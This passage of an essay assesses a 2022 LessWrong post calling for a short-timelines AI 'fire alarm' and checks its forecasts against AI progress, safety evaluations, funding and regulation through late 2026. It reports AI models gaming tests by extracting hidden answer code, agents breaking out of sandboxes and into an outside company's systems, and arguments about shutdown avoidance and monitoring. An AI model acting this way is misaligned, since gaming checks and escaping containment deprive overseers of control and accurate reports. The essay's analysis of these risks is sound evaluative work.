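# How the 2022 call by "Not Relevant" for a short-timelines fire alarm held up

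## What the post claimed, what it asked for and what was withdrawn

*It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) is a short post by a pseudonymous user called "Not Relevant". It appeared on 8 April 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum about clear reasoning whose members have long argued over the dangers of advanced AI. The author put the chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years at more than 30%, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm. On 10 April the author withdrew the call but stood by the probability. The forecast and the advice need separate judgement, because either could be good without the other. The forecast window runs from April 2025 to April 2029, so any score in December 2026 is provisional.

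Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. It has long been a main source of funding for AI safety work. On the forum, "short timelines" means the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI of comparable danger, is years rather than decades away. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

### The fire-alarm idea

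The fire alarm metaphor comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017). It starts from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later variations, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded 10% of the time. Each person looks to the others to learn whether fear is acceptable, and sees them staying calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving.

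Yudkowsky claimed that no AI result short of AGI itself would serve as a fire alarm, because people could always dispute what it meant. A computer's win at Go, for example, could mean that machines are getting close to general intelligence, or only that Go was easier than it looked. Even insiders misjudge how close a breakthrough is. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky imagined a late stage at which a flood of unsettling papers would lead some sceptics to say that AGI was perhaps 15 years away, while others kept protesting. Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, restated the argument to dispute it, arguing that people usually respond to a risk gradually, as evidence and discussion build up, rather than waiting for one decisive event.

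"Not Relevant" proposed that a trusted person could sound the alarm deliberately. Yudkowsky's argument leaves this possibility open, even if no event can serve as the alarm. The author asked who in EA could do it and suggested Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder of AI safety. A commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had a conflict of interest because his wife was president of the AI company Anthropic and, as he had said in an interview, the couple held equity in it.

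### The week's results

The author's evidence was a single week of announcements. Google presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which could work through multi-step word problems and explain why a joke was funny. OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which generates images from text descriptions. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), a blog post that quoted the plea at length that month, includes the DALL-E 2 link with the others.

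Two further links led to Twitter threads by robotics researchers at Google. Karol Hausman's thread was about SayCan, a method for getting a robot to carry out a loosely worded request. A language model rates how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step, and a separate component estimates how likely each skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. The robot performs the skill with the best combined score, then repeats the process. Andy Zeng's thread was about Socratic Models, in which separately trained models for language, images and sound exchange text. This lets them handle tasks they weren't jointly trained for, such as answering questions about a video.

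In the comments, the author argued that the papers together contained a large part of what one would need to build a real-world counterpart of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players by searching ahead through possible moves. In another comment, the author asked readers to imagine EfficientZero, a program that learns video games by building a model of the game and planning inside it, doing its planning in language. The author asked which of the necessary pieces had still not basically worked by the end of that week. The author expected the result to be about as capable as a dog, without the body, and said nobody could tell what a thousandfold increase in scale would add.

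The author declined to write this argument out in full, first citing a lack of time and then a fear of giving irresponsible readers a research plan. Readers therefore got only a hint of the forecast's central step, and those who did not already share the author's view had little to check. One commenter replied bluntly that, if the stakes were as described, the whole movement's progress might depend on such a write-up. Others questioned how much that week's announcements meant, since laboratories tend to bunch them before major conferences, though nobody in the thread could find a deadline that clearly explained this cluster.

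### What can be checked

In its main forecast, the post called it "very possible (>30%)" that the world was in the "crunch-time section" of short timelines, with three to seven years until Moore's law (the steady growth of computing power) and the priorities of AI organisations made AI systems extremely dangerous. The post gave only a lower bound for the probability and no test for "extremely dangerous". A footnote added that the danger would not depend on AI improving itself, since improvement by human engineers might be enough. If AI systems were not extremely dangerous by 2029, that would not refute the forecast, because an event with a 30% chance fails to happen more often than not.

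The author was more definite about agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. The post called it "altogether possible" that, with moderate iteration, people would soon build one capable of long-term decisions. When pressed in the comments, the author said that combining the published pieces would almost certainly not work immediately, but gave it a better than 30% chance of working within about five years of parallel research, or by April 2027.

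The author also made a prediction about reputations, without giving a probability. "Crying wolf isn't really a thing here", the author wrote, because even if AI had not run away within three years, by April 2025, the big changes would be obvious and the people who had raised the alarm would have predicted them correctly.

The post's remaining claims concern control. It said that nobody knew how to build a system that pursues goals without preventing its operators from switching it off. For most goals, taken literally, avoiding shutdown is the best way to achieve them. An AI with internet access would copy itself wherever it could, and its makers probably could not limit the damage after that. Every human invention has needed trial and error, but a system without an off-switch allows none, so the first serious mistake would be irreversible. Some of this describes the state of research in 2022,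 and some is a conditional prediction about machines that did not yet exist.

Several commenters challenged the prediction. One noted that no AI system had ever resisted being turned off, and that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, would not do so however well it played. Another argued that language models only predict text and have no goals to protect, and wanted to see an experiment in which an agent trained by reward did try to preserve itself. A third suggested training a model on statements that it ought to shut down when authorised people ask. The author called this "not the worst idea in the world" and conceded that it might be possible to align a roughly human-level system in controlled circumstances, but thought this would fail as soon as anyone retrained the whole model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results.

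### The requests

The author wanted the EA community to switch collectively to advocacy based on short timelines, and to staff a campaign among AI experts and their professional circles. The campaign's message was meant to reach nearly all major AI laboratories, including those in the United States, Britain and China. Its practical aim was to restrict the use of computing power so that nobody could accidentally release an agent with no reliable off-switch. The author also asked individual researchers not to build such systems or make them easier to build, and offered $1,000 to anyone who found a flaw in the argument that nobody had previously refuted.

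Not Relevant explained only in the comments how persuasion would lead to restrictions. The author reasoned that the Chinese and American governments take their policy from their experts, who change their minds mainly when their colleagues do. If both governments came to believe in the danger, it would be very hard to buy advanced chips anywhere else. Amazon's cloud business could refuse to rent processors to customers whose code nobody had checked. The author thought the world might "easily" gain a decade by monitoring the chip supply chain for large concentrations of computing power, educating large numbers of experts, and attaching to such work the stigma that surrounds experiments on human beings.

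### How the wording changed

The post that most people read was already milder than the original. Comments that quote the first version show how far it moved.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Present situation | "quite likely" in a fast takeoff | "very possible (>30%)" in the crunch time of short timelines |
| Time remaining | 2–5 years (April 2024 to April 2027) | 3–7 years (April 2025 to April 2029) |
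| What arrives | AGI | Extremely dangerous levels of capability |
| A long-term agent | "should not take long" | "altogether possible that it would not take long" |
| Form of advocacy | Mass public | Mass within-expert |

The forecast was changed quickly. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022), which offered a bet against the post on the evening of 9 April, already quoted the milder version. The post's author made each line about the forecast less confident or less precise, and the largest loss came from replacing AGI, which is already hard to define, with an undefined level of danger.

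The author used the term "fast takeoff" by mistake and acknowledged the error. A fast takeoff, or "FOOM" in forum slang, is a very rapid rise from human-level to far superhuman AI, usually through AI improving itself. Short timelines mean that human-level AI will arrive soon, and a person can believe in either without the other. One commenter objected that nobody should speak of a fast takeoff until AI was substantially speeding up AI research. The author agreed that this was not yet happening, changed the title, and later suggested that if AGI proved this straightforward to build, that might even be evidence against a rapid leap to superintelligence.

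The confusion also affected the advice. A commenter cited Karnofsky's view that a faster takeoff with fewer competing projects calls for direct work, meaning solving the technical problem in advance and attending to the culture of the few laboratories and governments likely to lead. In that case, mass advocacy would be the wrong approach. The author switched from public to expert advocacy in response to a different complaint, that public opinion moves slowly and might get in the experts' way. The author replied that AI researchers had been the intended audience all along, including those outside the companies capable of building AGI.

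### Objections in the first days

The most serious objection to the advice was that there was no plan. It came from a commenter who described regular contact with EA's leadership and found the week's progress upsetting. The commenter warned that if the movement turned itself into a fire alarm, nothing real might happen, and the movement would have used up its influence and might also lose its ability to think carefully. The commenter offered to argue for any strategy that looked likely to work.

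Another feared that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty policy to show that they were doing everything possible. The result would be badly aimed bans, stigma for researchers and a transfer of power to agencies over which EA had no influence. The author conceded that the risk was real and urged anyone planning independent efforts to coordinate them centrally.

The longest exchange concerned whether rival powers could agree to hold back. Critics pointed to nuclear weapons, which nine countries have even though control is helped by scarce materials and an inspection system that AI lacked. The author answered that none of the nine had used one since the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that the incentives for AI were better because whoever releases an uncontrolled AGI dies with everyone else, so a government that understood the problem would have nothing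 to gain by cheating. A critic replied that the temptation was to build a system just short of AGI, which could give one country a huge scientific and military lead. The author granted that nobody would be talked out of building those. That concession weakened the plan considerably, because a limit on computing power would restrict both kinds of system, and neither side could say where the line between them was.

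The author lost the argument about credibility. A commenter warned that "Crying wolf is always a thing" and argued that plenty of technologies have social effects, which is far from a 30% chance of catastrophe. The commenter added that the author had named no specific events and so could claim to have been basically right in almost any future. The author accepted the criticism about vagueness and missing tests but still rejected the commenter's much lower probabilities. The author had earlier told a reader who found the technical case unproven that the post was meant to coordinate people who had already reached the same conclusion, not really to persuade doubters.

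### The retraction of 10 April

On 10 April the author added a note above the post, calling it "rash and ill-conceived", without clearly defined goals, and apologising to everyone on the forum. The author said the post expressed exasperation at recent news, which they still thought had shortened timelines across the machine-learning field. They stood by their claims on the probability of "roughly-human AGI" but withdrew the statement that "we should pull the fire-alarm".

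The author gave two reasons. First, an alarm was unlikely to produce the calculated, concerted effort that successful coordination would need. Second, it was not clear that AGI built along the lines described could "quickly FOOM", which the author now called the main concern behind such an alarm. In a comment under the bet offer, the author added that the post had not been constructive.

The note does not mention computing restrictions or persuading experts, so it is unclear whether the author still wanted either without a general alarm. It is also unclear which forecast the author kept, because the note refers to "roughly-human AGI", while the 30% in the edited post is for "extremely dangerous" capability. Marginal Revolution said that the author had "retracted the argument", and quoted the apology but not the sentence in which the author kept the forecast.

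## AI progress and outside forecasts since April 2022

Readers can check the post's main forecast of extreme danger against later events, along with its claims about long-term agents, obvious change by April 2025 and the lack of a reliable off-switch. How bold these claims were depends on what other people believed the week the post was published.

### Expectations in April 2022

Metaculus, a website that collects probability estimates from volunteers, had a long-running question on when AGI would arrive. Commenters under *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* reported that the median answer had moved from 2043 to 2039 during the week of the announcements, and that the forecasts implied about a 25% chance of arrival before April 2029. That is close to the post's 30%, although the post's figure was for danger rather than the arrival of AGI. A second Metaculus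 question with a stricter definition had dates about a decade later. Metaculus used a median that favoured recent entries and ignored forecasters' past records, so about 18 new entries could noticeably shift the result of a question that 298 people had answered.

Holden Karnofsky, whom the post had suggested as the person to raise the alarm, had longer timelines. In his blog series *The Most Important Century* (2021), he put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, at more than 10% by 2036 and roughly 50% by 2060.

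Readers of the post disagreed widely. One put "this 3-7 year thing" at about 10%, "maybe a bit less", and thought EA organisations should keep most of their attention on longer horizons. Another strongly doubted that AGI had even a 10% chance within ten years. A machine-learning researcher was closer to the author's view, putting 80% on a wait of 2 to 15 years. This commenter had once expected to wait 60 to 90 years, but had shortened the estimate after AlphaGo and again after the language model GPT-2.

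AI researchers' forecasts had hardly changed since 2016. In a survey AI Impacts published in August 2022, their median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2059, compared with 2061 in 2016. A reader who had expected a large shift later admitted the mistake in the thread. Not Relevant's 30% estimate was therefore a little above the Metaculus crowd's and far above the typical AI researcher's.

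### Big changes by April 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight months after the post, and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That month it also announced plugins that let ChatGPT use the internet and run code. A reader returned to the thread the same month to ask whether the danger was still "just a theoretical thing".

The prediction of obvious change came true well before its deadline. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annual revenue of about $6.4 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI. A year later the total, now including Elon Musk's xAI, was $30.4 billion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026. Public alarm did not grow in proportion. In 2025 only about 0.6% of Americans named computers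 or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are much weaker evidence for the claim about extreme danger. They showed that language models were improving quickly and that ordinary people wanted to use them. Neither showed that an AI system could escape its operators' control or cause a catastrophe, and both were released before the forecast period began. The first version of ChatGPT acted only when a user sent it a message. A sceptic in 2022 could have predicted a hugely popular chatbot and still put the chance of disaster at 1%.

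### Agents and the length of their tasks

The best-known measure of AI agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's "time horizon" is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

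In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks that take people that long about half the time. They found that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend back from o3's release in April 2025 gives a horizon of about nine minutes at GPT-4's release and about three minutes in the week of the post. Progress then sped up.

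| Model | When METR published its figure | Time horizon, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

The newest figure comes from an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports it second-hand from the news site The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR changed its tasks over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

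Even people who follow the measure closely guessed too low. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by March she thought this much too conservative. She also warned against taking the numbers literally, because METR had so few very long tasks that its range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

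Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

A week-long horizon also does not mean that an AI can replace an employee for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, and that the tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

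*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI models can complete with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's internal figure was only about 12 minutes. One reply is that Anthropic's models may be far ahead, but Anthropic has not published comparable data.

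Not Relevant thought working agents were possible by April 2027, and they arrived early, at least for software. The author's hints about their design, which drew on game-playing programs, were less accurate. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to further training of general models and to letting them work through intermediate steps before they answer. The prediction is still only partly fulfilled for long-term decisions in messy settings.

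### Two readings of "extremely dangerous"

The main forecast is harder to judge because the author never defined the danger. AI could count as extremely dangerous once it can carry out cyberattacks as well as human experts, or only once it can take control away from people.

The narrow reading has strong support. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in its coming Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on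 the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

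AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, was more reserved. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra was also hardly better than its predecessor at evasion, succeeding at about half of the evasion challenges. Even with these limits, the models can fairly be described as capable of expert-level cyberattacks, and they reached that level in the second year of the forecast window. There is supporting evidence from biology, where several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

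On the broad reading, the event has not happened. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. In November METR (2026) judged it unlikely, though uncertain, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Outsiders cannot check much of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

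If AI's limited ability is the main protection, that protection may not last until April 2029. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, describes how quickly AI companies are delegating their own research to AI. Anthropic's figures show that AI agents led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and make the important decisions about training and release, but the companies expect AI to be able to develop its successors without people in 2027 or 2028, which is within the forecast window. That would remove much of the protection METR identified, though it would not by itself mean that humans had lost control.

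The broad reading is closer to what Not Relevant meant, because the post was about a system that nobody can stop and never mentioned a skilled hacking tool under human direction. The cyberattack results are evidence that AI now has one capability such a system would need, but it would be generous to count them as fulfilling the whole forecast.

### The off-switch

The claim about off-switches had two parts, and one has held up better than the other. As a description of research, it still largely holds. Pistillo and colleagues quote AI company leaders who admit that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Companies cannot guarantee that an agent will pursue only the goals they intended, and testing is getting harder because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

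The post also predicted that a goal-seeking AI with internet access would escape, and that its makers would get no second attempt. So far, developers have had several more attempts. In 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of its systems and then resumed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further pauses and central controls for halting models. Pistillo and colleagues count a series of such incidents during the year, involving all the leading companies. They call these "bounded" losses of control, meaning that they could do great damage but people can still contain them.

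OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Engineers can evidently use such failures to train later models to behave better, a process of trial and error that "Not Relevant" thought impossible. But the off-switches that companies rely on are mostly outside the model, in monitoring software and network controls. Nobody has tested them against a system much more capable than its operators, which was the case that worried the author.

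### Scoring a 30% forecast

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a probability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The calculation here treats the post's "more than 30%" as exactly 30%.

A 30% forecast scores 0.49 (0.7 squared) if the event happens and 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it does not. The reader who said 10% would score 0.81 or 0.01. Lower scores are better, so Not Relevant would win by 0.32 if the event happened and lose by 0.08 if it did not. On average, the 30% forecast does better whenever the true chance is above 20%.

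A single outcome can favour one forecast over another, but it cannot show that 30% was the right number. Someone who says 30% thinks the event will probably not happen, and if it does, someone who said 60% scores better. Testing whether a forecaster's 30% can be trusted would take many such forecasts, about three in ten of which should come true. If AI does become extremely dangerous by April 2029, that is three times as likely under the 30% forecast as under the 10% one. If it does not, the evidence favours the 10% forecast, but only by a factor of about 1.3.

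On the narrow reading, expert-level hacking, the event has already happened, and Not Relevant has the better score, 0.49 against 0.81 (lower is better). That comparison is unfair to the other reader, who gave a 10% forecast in response to the post's undefined phrase and might have given expert-level hacking a much higher chance. The broad reading can't be scored yet because 28 months of the window remain. If the window closed now, the 10% forecast would have the better score, 0.01 against 0.09.

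### How the dates have moved

Since 2022 most forecasters have moved towards the post's view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s. Forecasts on Metaculus questions with specific tests for AGI had gone from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

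AI researchers also shortened their timelines, after the delay that had surprised readers of the post. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when RAND published its review, but it was too early to measure how researchers reacted to the agents of 2025 and 2026.

Accurate short-term predictions have not settled who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts that 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, had made for 2025. Half of these people expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The group's median forecasts were close on most tests of AI ability, but too low on cybersecurity. The median forecast also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to "high", which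 the company did. People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it sooner. Someone can predict next year's test scores correctly and still doubt that the scores reflect how well AI does real work.

Some forecast dates are still very distant. In the survey that gave 2047 for machines able to do every task, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, though that too had moved earlier, from 2164. Part of the gap is the difference between what machines can do and what employers adopt, and part is wording, since rephrasing the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues found that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still give very different dates.

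## What EA funders, organisations and governments did afterwards

Much of what Not Relevant asked for in April 2022 has since happened in some form, usually later than the author wanted and for other reasons. EA's largest funder now spends heavily in case AGI is near, and leading AI researchers, a few of them Chinese, have publicly warned of human extinction. Governments have written rules about computing power, but the main rules don't stop anyone from running a capable agent without a reliable off-switch.

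### Funding

Open Philanthropy's accounts show little sign of an alarm in 2022. Alexander Berger, Karnofsky's co-chief executive at the time, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that grants across all causes came to more than $650 million, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. He gave no separate total for AI.

Two financial shocks had more effect that year. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about half, largely because its main donor, Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, owned a lot of Meta stock, which fell in value. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud, which ended its Future Fund, a source of AI safety money that had quickly become a major one. A comment under the post had advised organisations short of money to ask Open Philanthropy or FTX.

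Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. The fund's collapse cut the money he expected for preventing global catastrophes by more than half. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that the value of grants grows with the logarithm of the money in a field, so halving the money doubles the value of the next dollar. This gave it a reason to spend more on AI that was unrelated to timelines. But it also raised its standard for such grants, and in 2023 it mostly hired staff while its spending on catastrophic risks barely grew.

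Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has published clearer figures for recent years. The annual totals below come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), by its president, Emily Oehlsen. The figures for technical research come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| Year | AI safety commitments | Technical safety research alone |
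|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | No figure yet |

The commitments cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people. Oehlsen does not mention policy grants in that total, so it can't be used to estimate spending on the government restrictions that Not Relevant wanted. Outside counts are lower. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* attributes $63.6 million to Open Philanthropy in 2024, out of $111.2 million from all the funders it lists. Still, the funder's own total is set to grow about sixfold in two years, and the funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

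In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that his organisation, a funder, had been too slow to increase its spending on technical safety. He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants, and said the organisation had not noticed quickly enough that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

In 2025 Claire Zabel, a longtime member of staff, started a team to decide what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Not Relevant had raised much the same problem with EA's leaders three years earlier. The funder also makes decisions faster now. Most grants need the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, the funder approved $10 million for it. Its largest AI safety grant so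 far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

### Leaders and organisations

Karnofsky did leave grantmaking to work on AI, but he chose to explore safety standards rather than sound an alarm. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced on 23 February that he would step away on 8 March. Under the standards he had in mind, AI companies would agree not to build or release systems judged too risky in a systematic evaluation. The companies would police themselves at first, and governments might take over later. He thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade but put the chance at no more than 50%.

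Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025. His conflict of interest remained. In the discussion of *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), a reader suggested that few people stood to lose more money from a pause in AI development than he did. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her Anthropic equity. If he had led a campaign to restrict computing power, his opponents would very likely have raised this conflict regularly.

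Other parts of the movement made the switch in 2025. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, decided to focus on helping people work on the transition to AGI. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, argued in *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI* that the movement should make that transition a central mission. His version was wider than the post's, because it included the concentration of power among a few people and the moral status of AI systems as well as the danger of losing control of AI.

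Some members think this has gone too far. They joined around 2015, when global poverty came first, animal welfare second and AGI was a minority interest. They doubt that AGI is near and feel that discussion of it has displaced the conversations that attracted them. Their complaint is stronger about attention than about money, since Oehlsen says Coefficient Giving is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals in 2026.

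### Persuading the experts

A public campaign among AI experts began about a year after the post, and EA's leadership did not start it. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories also asked governments to track large pools of computing power, which was close to Not Relevant's proposal. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of the three companies paused.

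All three did sign the next appeal. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger. The statement did not commit signatories to any action, which probably helps explain why people racing to build the technology signed it.

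EA money did play a part here, since Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety. But Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023) records a final payment of about $1.87 million that October, enough for roughly one more year of operations. A movement that had collectively switched to expert advocacy would probably not have stopped funding the organiser of its most famous success five months later.

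Not Relevant had also wanted to reach China, and asked in the comments whom anyone could call at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading laboratory. The May statement's few Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not the heads of China's big AI companies. Later that year Open Philanthropy's grantees helped bring Chinese and American scientists together for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, and in March 2024 the Beijing Academy co-hosted the second.

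China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at Britain's safety summit in November 2023. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and 15 other companies made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments. So the author was too pessimistic about whether anyone would respond. However, all these pledges are voluntary, and companies have kept building more capable systems while honouring them.

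### Rules on computing power

The first big government restriction came on 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT, when the United States limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A commenter on the post had said that the world lacked the infrastructure for top-down control of AI. The export rules showed that a government can restrict the supply of advanced chips, as Not Relevant had claimed. But the American government wanted to hold back a rival's military and technology, and it left American laboratories free to use as many chips as they could buy. It also later loosened the rules, when President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

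Other rules use computing power to decide which developers must report to the authorities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, along with their safety test results. It also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. This was the closest any government came to the author's idea of having Amazon screen its cloud customers, although the companies would have checked customers' identities rather than their code. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

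The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Under both laws, a developer that meets these requirements can still train a model of any size.

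American politicians are now discussing limits on AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and prohibit systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not passed, and the libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Commenters on the 2022 post had a similar dispute over where to draw the line.

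On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another kind of limit, The Next Web reported. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may surpass people, and would raise that ceiling only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, offering to work with them but objecting that developers could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. The plan comes closer to the post's aim than a reporting rule does, because it would hold back the strongest developers at home, but for now it is only a proposal from one of the companies it would bind.

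### Whether the post caused any of this

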